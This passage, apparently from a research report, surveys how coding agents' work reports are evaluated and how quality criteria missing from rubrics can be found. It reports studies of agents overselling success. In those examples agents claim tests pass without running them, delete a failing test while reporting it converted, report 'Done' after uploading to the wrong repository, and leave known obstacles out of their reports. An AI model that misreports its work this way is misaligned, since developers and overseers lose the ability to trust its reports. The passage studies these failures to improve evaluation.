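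A short report can still be accurate, and a developer seldom needs to know about every file the agent opened. Suppose that one of an agent's 59 actions was to delete a failing test. A report with four true claims would have an omission rate of 93% whether or not it mentioned the deletion. Because the measure counts every action equally, it underrepresents, in Messick's terms, what makes a report informative. It is also a poor warning sign, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a measure closer to what a reader needs, which compares how well the report and the execution record answer the same questions about the state of the task.

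Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but the model they used failed their check. Without seeing the model's verdicts, they hand-coded 99 claims it had judged. The model classified 67% of the claims as supported by the log, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Agreement was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case the agent had reported "All tests pass", but the commands it had run only searched the text of the test files.

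They therefore published the model's overall figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, without drawing any conclusion from it. They argue that the omission result still holds, because a lenient model can only credit reports with mentioning too many actions, which understates omission. The model also rejected seven claims that the hand coding accepted, and errors of that kind overstate omission. But each report makes so few claims that neither kind of error could change the omission figure much.

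They also found that reports resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent has departed from it. This result is partly built into the measure, so it does not by itself show that agents report what they intended to do, which would be worrying. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log. The report then cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so only a session that departs from the plan can produce a positive score.

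### How often reports overstate success

Two other studies of SWE-chat give very different rates of false reporting. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 randomly sampled reports by hand. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted or did not establish it. For example, one report said a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a button to load more items.

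Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model judge to measure how often agents severely oversold their success in about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

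| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of 435 reports |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The first two rates differ by a factor of about twenty, apparently mostly because the studies count different things. The 37% is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to check a report before accepting the work, while the 1.8% is more useful to someone looking for serious misconduct. Zhang's team designed its judge to avoid false alarms about severe cases. The two sets of sessions in Zhang's study involved different users, tasks and models, so the lower rate at Transluce has no obvious single cause.

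In one of Zhang's examples, an agent could not convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test and then reported that it had converted the integration tests. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its report, so it had noticed the problem but given it too little weight.

Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The tests provided evidence about the code but did not check where it was uploaded. The collection could not include faults that neither the user nor the agent noticed.

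Telling a model what to look for helped it find more of these errors. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a report contained unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of those the human annotators had marked. A version that checked each claim against the categories of error from the earlier cases found 87.0% and raised proportionally fewer false alarms. The second version also had to give evidence for each verdict, which may explain part of the improvement.

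Even a perfect check of this kind would not reveal a quality missing from both the work and the report.

### Obstacles that agents do not mention

A new model can get worse at reporting while its other behaviour stays the same or improves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, describes two models that scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden this decline, which OpenAI could see only because it tested for that omission.

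OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. Instructions suit this problem because the models already had the information they left out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for the models, describes the obstacles as "known". Developers who run the same models in other software may need to write similar instructions.

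### Outcomes that nobody scored at the time

The fate of code after the agent's last message can depend on qualities that no report or score covers. Suppose a company uses both A and B from the earlier worked example, and over the next year every change to B, the harder one to maintain, takes an extra day. The company pays for those days even if nobody there has ever thought of scoring maintainability. Later developers and users respond to anything that gets in their way, including problems that a rubric doesn't score because its author didn't write them down.

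One of the earliest such outcomes is whether developers keep an agent's code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits, the saved versions of a project. Some of the discarded code was probably poor, but developers also discard code because they changed their minds or the agent was only trying out an idea.

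*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have involved AI.

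The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, though it might have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

A developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault and judging that removing the change is better than repairing it, so code that is wordy or awkwardly structured may stay in place for years. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

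The company also reviewed its code differently by the end. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had chosen the number of merged changes as its measure of success, and that number did not reflect these changes in review.

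In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of getting code to users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

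| Activity | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience.

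### Why outcomes rarely identify the missing quality

Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were little used because they were poor or because people take time to discover new apps. Even if the apps were poor, download figures would not show whether they were slow, confusing, unsafe or copies of existing apps.

Delay makes this harder. Poor maintainability may cause no problems until someone needs to change the code, which can be long after a two-week check for bug fixes or a three-month count of downloads. By then other developers may have edited the code, and the company may have replaced the model that wrote it.

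At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The new code may have contained more bugs, or developers may have used their AI tools to clear a backlog of old ones. He and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no records linking each fix to the defect it repaired.

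Reviewers can catch a fault before it affects the outcome. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developers. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. If reviewers were catching problems, those problems would lead to longer reviews rather than reverted code. Reviewers might have named the missing quality in their comments, but a count of comments does not show what they objected to.

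Detecting differences in rare outcomes also requires a lot of data. Suppose developers revert 3% of the changes that have some unnamed flaw and 2% of the rest. An analyst would need about 3,800 changes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would first have to know which changes had the flaw. Comparing agent-written changes with human-written ones avoids the need to identify the flawed changes, but other differences between the two groups, such as task difficulty, could then explain the result.

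### Human bottlenecks

The gap between commits and releases may not come from any fault in the code. Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains after an agent has written the code, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this effect can be. Let X be the amount of code, H the amount of human effort, and Y the software released:

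Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, Y does too. Raising X to 2.8 while H stays at 1 raises Y only to 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26. Doubling H as well would bring Y to 2.27. The formula does not include code quality, so releases would lag behind even if all the code were excellent.

The company's records fit this reading. Its pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The share of reverted changes stayed flat, as one would expect if the code were as good as before. Demand for new apps could be weak because people have little time to try them.

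A bottleneck in review could still reflect a problem with the code, because the time a reviewer needs depends partly on how clear the code is. METR's maintainers, for instance, rejected some changes for their quality even though they passed the tests. If agents wrote code that was easier to check, the same reviewers could approve more of it, and releases would rise without any increase in H. Figures for commits, reviews and releases can't be used to tell whether reviewers are short of time because there is too much code or because the code is hard to review.

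## Methods for finding qualities that nobody listed in advance

Counts of releases or reverted changes may be a sign that something is wrong with an agent's work, but they rarely show what it is. The people who use or review the work can often identify the problem if their answers aren't limited to a list of known criteria. Psychologists were working on ways to ask such open questions in the 1950s.

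### Critical incidents and repertory grids

Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, described a method that grew out of the US Army Air Forces' selection of aircrews during the Second World War. Investigators collect accounts of specific occasions when someone did a job notably well or badly, including what the person did and what resulted. They then group the actions to produce a list of what the job requires. Researchers later interviewed 27 consultant surgeons this way to identify the non-technical skills surgeons use in the operating theatre.

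People can often remember a time when a quality mattered even if they have never named it. Software maintainers might list correctness, tests and documentation when asked what makes a good change. But if they are asked about the last agent-written change that wasted an afternoon of their time, one of them might describe an error message so vague that nobody could trace the failure. Clear error messages then become a candidate criterion.

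Flanagan considered coverage adequate once another hundred incidents added only two or three new behaviours. By then, the people supplying the incidents have little new to report, but other people might still have much to add. The method also favours problems that people remember, so code that takes every reader two extra minutes to understand may never be reported as an incident, even though the minutes add up. Practitioners interpret "critical incident" differently, according to a University of Warwick collection of definitions, so a company would have to settle on one definition before comparing its teams.

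The American psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955. It draws out people's criteria by having them make comparisons instead of list the criteria from memory. Kelly asked clients to consider three people they knew and say how two of them were alike and different from the third. An answer such as "those two are relaxed and she is tense" gives a contrast in the client's own words. Kelly called this contrast a construct, though Cronbach and Meehl used that term in a different sense. After several rounds with different trios, the client rates everyone on every contrast.

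The same interview works with pieces of code. Suppose a maintainer compares four changes, three at a time, and comes up with two contrasts. The maintainer then rates each change from 1 to 5 on both.

| | Change K | Change L | Change M | Change N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Breaks easily (1) or holds up (5) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Brings its own conventions (1) or reads like the rest of the project (5) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

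The "holds up" ratings follow the test results, so they add nothing to the metric. The conventions ratings separate K from L and M from N, which the tests do not. With only four changes, this pattern could easily be chance, but it gives the company something specific to check. The grid also depends on which changes the maintainer sees. If all four ignored the project's conventions to the same degree, the maintainer would have no difference in conventions to report.

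### Criteria that change during grading

Reading more of the work can also change what people look for. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners with experience building products on language models set up an automatic evaluation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people, places or organisations from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposed criteria that they could edit, delete or add to. They graded outputs as good or bad while thinking aloud, for up to 40 minutes.

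Eight of the nine practitioners were pleased with how well the proposed criteria matched what they wanted. But grading then led several of them to change their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had started by failing any output that contained an item other than a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

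A grader who adds a criterion after seeing a new type of failure has learned something about the work, but one who loosens a criterion from "all" to "most" may have either learned what matters or grown used to the model's mistakes. The study can't distinguish these two explanations because it had no independent measure of quality. It was also small and used a single short task. One practitioner admitted to giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so some changes in graders' standards probably went unrecorded.

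*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool based on the idea that people discover criteria by working with outputs. The paper argues that to score outputs, people must also compare groups of them to learn which criteria separate a high score from a low one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to treat an answer with more references as more credible, regardless of the references' quality. A criterion that emerges during grading therefore needs testing before it goes into a rubric.

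### Model-written rubrics compared with experts' rubrics

Having a model list the criteria would be much cheaper. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the experts' criteria models recover. They took 1,147 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, had experts write short yes/no criteria for each request, and compared these with the criteria that models wrote.

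One user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required asking the user for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so a judge applying them preferred an answer with a made-up rate of 3% to one that asked for the rate.

Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. Some of their methods gave the model past rubrics to learn from. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, worked on financial research, where a criterion often contains a figure that the answer must reach. They counted a generated criterion as a match only if it had the same figure.

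| Study | Rubrics | Share of experts' criteria matched |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | General requests, five methods | 26–54% |
| Deng and colleagues | Same benchmark, Qwen3.7-flash | 36–46% |
| Deng and colleagues | Same benchmark, Qwen3.8-flash | 53–57% |
| Deng and colleagues | Medical questions, Qwen3.7-flash | 15–27% |
| Lee and colleagues | Finance, one request to a model | 33–46% |
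| Lee and colleagues | Finance, agents following experts' guidance | 41–81% |

Part of the improvement with Qwen3.8-flash probably came from the model writing more criteria. Working from the request alone, it matched 53% of the experts' criteria, compared with 40% for Qwen3.7-flash, but only 29% of its own criteria matched an expert's, compared with 41% for Qwen3.7-flash.

The gaps make verdicts less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had seven judge models choose between the two answers, first with criteria the models had written and then with the experts' criteria. Accuracy rose by 22 to 28 percentage points, for example from 60.4% to 82.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary work, because the benchmark consists of pairs chosen to be difficult, many with a worse answer that looks more impressive. Generating more rubrics with the same model did not help. GPT-4o-mini's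 accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32, which suggests that it kept proposing the same kinds of criteria.

How much of an expert rubric a model recovers depends heavily on what counts as a match. Lee and colleagues found that ignoring the figures raised the coverage of the simpler methods to between 47% and 95%. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) measured overlap on 105 medical questions, using a score that combines coverage with the share of generated criteria that match. The score was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

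They therefore tried a more practical test, in which GPT-5.6-Terra revised its answers to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric, and counted how many of the experts' unmet criteria the revised answers satisfied. The net gain was 11% with rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and indistinguishable from zero with rubrics by two other models. Answers revised to fail the generated rubric stopped meeting 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. A model-written rubric may thus be a reasonable way to detect answers that get worse, but it gives little help in finding what good answers still lack.

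The experts' rubrics are also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues had their experts write criteria without seeing any answers, to avoid being influenced by a particular one. Given Shankar's study, such rubrics probably omit whatever people notice only when they see the work. Deng and colleagues found that one method matched fewer expert criteria than a simpler method but led to more accurate verdicts, and suggested that useful criteria may lie outside the experts' lists. In the finance study, three in-house analysts compared 45 generated rubrics with the experts' originals without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. A method that recovers an expert's list may therefore still miss qualities that the expert left out.

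### A procedure using pairs that tie on the score

A more direct approach is to look for differences in quality among outputs that the metric scores the same. Suppose a company has an agent write troubleshooting guides for its customers. The company's rubric covers accuracy, completeness, clarity and formatting. The figures below are invented.

1. **Find the ties.** The company has the agent write several guides to each problem and picks 60 pairs. The guides in a pair deal with the same problem and have the same mark on every criterion, not just the same total. Otherwise an expert might prefer a guide simply because it was more accurate, with the other guide's better formatting making up the difference in points.

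2. **Ask experts to choose and explain.** Two support engineers who have never seen the rubric read each pair separately, in an order shuffled for each of them. They choose the guide they would rather send to a customer and write down why. They agree on 42 of the 60 pairs. Experts with nothing in common would agree on about 30, and would reach 42 less than once in 500 tries.

3. **Group the reasons.** Two other people sort the 120 reasons independently and compare their groups. Many of the reasons concern clarity, which the rubric already covers, so the judge may be marking clarity badly. But 34 are remarks such as "I'd know whether the restart had worked" or "you can't tell if you're done". The company turns them into a question that anyone can answer: does the guide explain how to check that each step has worked?

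4. **Test the criterion on fresh choices.** The company draws 100 new tied pairs. Assistants who don't know what the experts will choose answer the question for each guide, and the answers differ in 50 pairs. New experts, who have not heard of the criterion, choose the guide with the checks in 36 of those 50, which again would happen by luck less than once in 500 tries.

5. **Test it on outcomes.** The company randomly shows each customer one guide from a tied pair whose guides differ on the criterion. Of 1,000 customers who see a guide without checks, 300 go on to contact support, compared with 220 of the 1,000 who see one with checks.

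6. **Repeat with different people.** The company adds the criterion, finds new ties under the longer rubric and asks customers instead of engineers. The customers might object to guides that assume the reader has an administrator's password, which no engineer had noticed because every engineer has one.

The fourth step is necessary because a reason can be common without predicting anything. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of length, which may differ between the responses in many pairs although the longer one wins only about half the time. To include pairs that do not tie, the company can fit

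ln[P / (1 − P)] = αΔS + βΔc

where P is the probability that an expert chooses the first guide, ΔS is its lead in score, and Δc is 1 if only the first guide meets the new criterion, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. If β is clearly above zero, the criterion predicts choices beyond what the score predicts. In the 50 tied pairs ΔS is zero and P is 0.72 for the guide with checks, so β is about 0.94.

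Even then, the checks may only be a sign of something else, such as more care throughout the guide. Editing a guide can test whether the checks themselves make it better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) takes a response that violates a proposed criterion, changes it to comply, and rejects the criterion if the result is no better. One proposed criterion required two separate reasoning steps in an answer about prime numbers. Splitting a good one-step justification in two did not improve it, so the method rejected the criterion. The company could likewise add checks to guides that lack them and ask experts to compare the versions. This test matters most if the company plans to train the agent on the new criterion, because the agent may learn to add checks without taking any more care.

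The company can also ask the agent which guide in each pair has the checks. This would help show whether the agent, in its own reviews, noticed the quality but didn't score it, or didn't notice it.

None of this will reveal a quality that all of the agent's guides lack. Adding guides by technical writers or other models makes such a quality easier to find.

Where experts already comment on drafts, starting from their comments takes less effort. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a rubric from reviewers' comments, use it to predict comments on other passages, and revise it where the predictions were wrong. On new documents, the final rubrics raised the predicted comments' average match with the reference comments from 2.90 to 4.93 out of 10. Most of the gain came from artificial tasks in which a model had written the comments from an existing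 rubric. The match rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 on real reviews of research proposals, and from 7.98 to 8.71 on real essay reviews. Comments also cover only what reviewers chose to mention. Making reviewers choose between two equally scored pieces can reveal a preference they would not have written down.

### Taste, habit and dislike of AI work

The experts' reasons may have little to do with quality. The engineers might favour guides that resemble their own, or mark down anything that reads as if a machine had written it. Lee and colleagues found that some of their analysts' objections to the generated rubrics were matters of taste. For example, some analysts wanted points for every intermediate step and others did not, which the researchers treated as a choice for each institution. Other objections identified real faults, such as missing steps or too many points for a minor part of the question.

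Hiding the source of each text from readers reduces the risk that they will look for qualities that favour one source. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, describe a Korean study in which three readers learned which essays came from language models and then helped to develop the rubric. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher than the students' on a 100-point scale. The students' essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on these criteria. It is therefore hard to know whether the students really wrote more naturally or the readers had begun to look for qualities that would favour human writing.

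In the tied-pairs procedure, the two guides usually come from the same agent, so a general dislike of AI can't favour either one, though a dislike of some typical AI phrasing could. Hiding the author may not be enough if the experts can guess who it is, so the company should ask for their guesses and check whether these predict their choices. It could also show the same guide to some experts as a colleague's work and to others as an agent's. If only the experts who believe an agent wrote it complain about missing checks, they are reacting to the label.

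Human-written controls, which METR used for code, help show whether experts judge human and agent work by the same standard. They do if they reject human-written guides for lacking checks as often as they reject the agent's, but that standard may still be a habit of the profession.

When experts depart from a score in the same way, personal taste is a less likely explanation. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts compared items that a score had already ranked. If two experts independently depart from the score in 30% of comparisons each, they should disagree with each other in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts, which suggests that the experts share a criterion the score lacks.

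Variation in difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose each expert departs from the score in 10% of easy comparisons and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The overall rate is still 30%, but the expected disagreement is only 34% (the average of 18% and 50%), even though the experts share no criterion. The researchers therefore compared experts only within groups of comparisons where the score's lead was of similar size. When they estimated the error rates on half of the comparisons and tested them on the other half, 93.5% of the pairs still fell below the prediction. Tied pairs avoid most of this complication because the score favours neither piece.

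Experts with the same training may agree on a quality out of shared habit rather than insight, so the best check is whether the quality improves outcomes. For example, satisfying an engineer's taste in prose would not reduce the number of customers who contact support. Some qualities have no easily measured outcome, though, and a shared taste can be a legitimate requirement. If all of a project's maintainers insist on one naming style, an agent that ignores it will have trouble getting its changes merged, even if the style has no other merit.

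All these checks take experts' time. At six minutes for each choice with a written reason, the first 60 pairs took the two engineers 12 hours between them. At three minutes each, the 100 fresh choices took another five hours. The total of 17 hours for one tested criterion is less than the 40 hours that FrontierCode's developers spent on each task, but every repetition with new experts takes about as long again, and many rounds will find nothing. Grading takes less time once the criterion is a yes/no question. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* reports that precise yes/no questions took about half as long to answer as rating scales and produced better agreement, among non-experts as well as experts.

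### Estimating how many kinds of fault remain

Before paying for another round, the company wants to know how much is left to find. Biologists face a similar question when they count animals they cannot all catch, and they usually answer it with a method called capture-recapture. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) trace the method to Petersen's 1896 work on fish and Lincoln's 1930 work on waterfowl. They point out that the method applies to any search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

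Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ = 12 kinds of fault in a set of guides, another finds n₂ = 10, and m = 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, the 10 kinds on the second list are also half of the total N:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 kinds between them, which leaves about four of the estimated 20 unfound. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a common correction for small numbers, which gives an estimated total of (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or 19.4. Webster and Kemp show that the widely used estimates are often too small.

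The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding a fault makes the other neither more nor less likely to find it. Two copies of one model violate this badly. Their lists can overlap heavily because the copies are alike, even when their search was not thorough, and the estimate is then too low. If each copy finds 12 kinds of fault and 11 are the same, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 11 = 13.1, barely more than the 13 they have already found between them. Suppose the first copy was the reviewer with 12 kinds in the earlier example, and the reviewer with 10 was a human expert. The expert found four kinds that the first copy missed. The second copy added only one new kind, so the two copies together missed at least three.

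Real copies of a model vary more than this, but the estimate can still be far too low. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, or about 64. Separate reviews by that model overlapped by 52.2%. If the same overlap applied to the planted errors, each review found about 49 errors and the two had about 33 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 71 errors, with seven still unfound, but the reviews had actually missed 86.

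Using reviewers with nothing in common only partly solves the problem, because some faults are harder for everyone to see. Suppose there are 10 obvious kinds of fault, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 20 subtle kinds, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11 kinds, and 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 of these are found by both. The estimate is then 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, which is half the true total of 30. Faults that neither reviewer can perceive don't affect the calculation at all, so the result is safest read as a minimum.

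Software engineers have used this method since at least the work of Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs without knowing the true number of defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of inspectors for a suitable estimate. When there are several reviewers, a large number of faults that only one of them found suggests that all of them missed many more.

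When counting kinds of fault, unlike kinds of fish, someone has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same kind. "Hard to follow" and "steps in the wrong order" might be one kind or two. The table shows how much the example depends on these decisions.

| Kinds judged to be on both lists | Estimated total | Found by either reviewer | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
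| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The number of kinds also doesn't measure their importance, and one missing criterion may matter more than ten others. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimates importance by comparing how well the criteria found so far predict people's preferences with how well a fuller model predicts them, then calculating how valuable a single undiscovered criterion would have to be to account for the difference. For upvotes on jokes, it would need to be at least as valuable as everything found in the best round of searching, which is quite possible. For upvotes on stories, it would need to be at least 22 times as valuable, so the remaining preference for some stories over others more likely consists of many small influences, or of something that readers respond to but cannot put into words. The estimate assumes that earlier rounds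 tended to find the more important criteria first, so an important criterion that none of the searchers could notice could still make it wrong.
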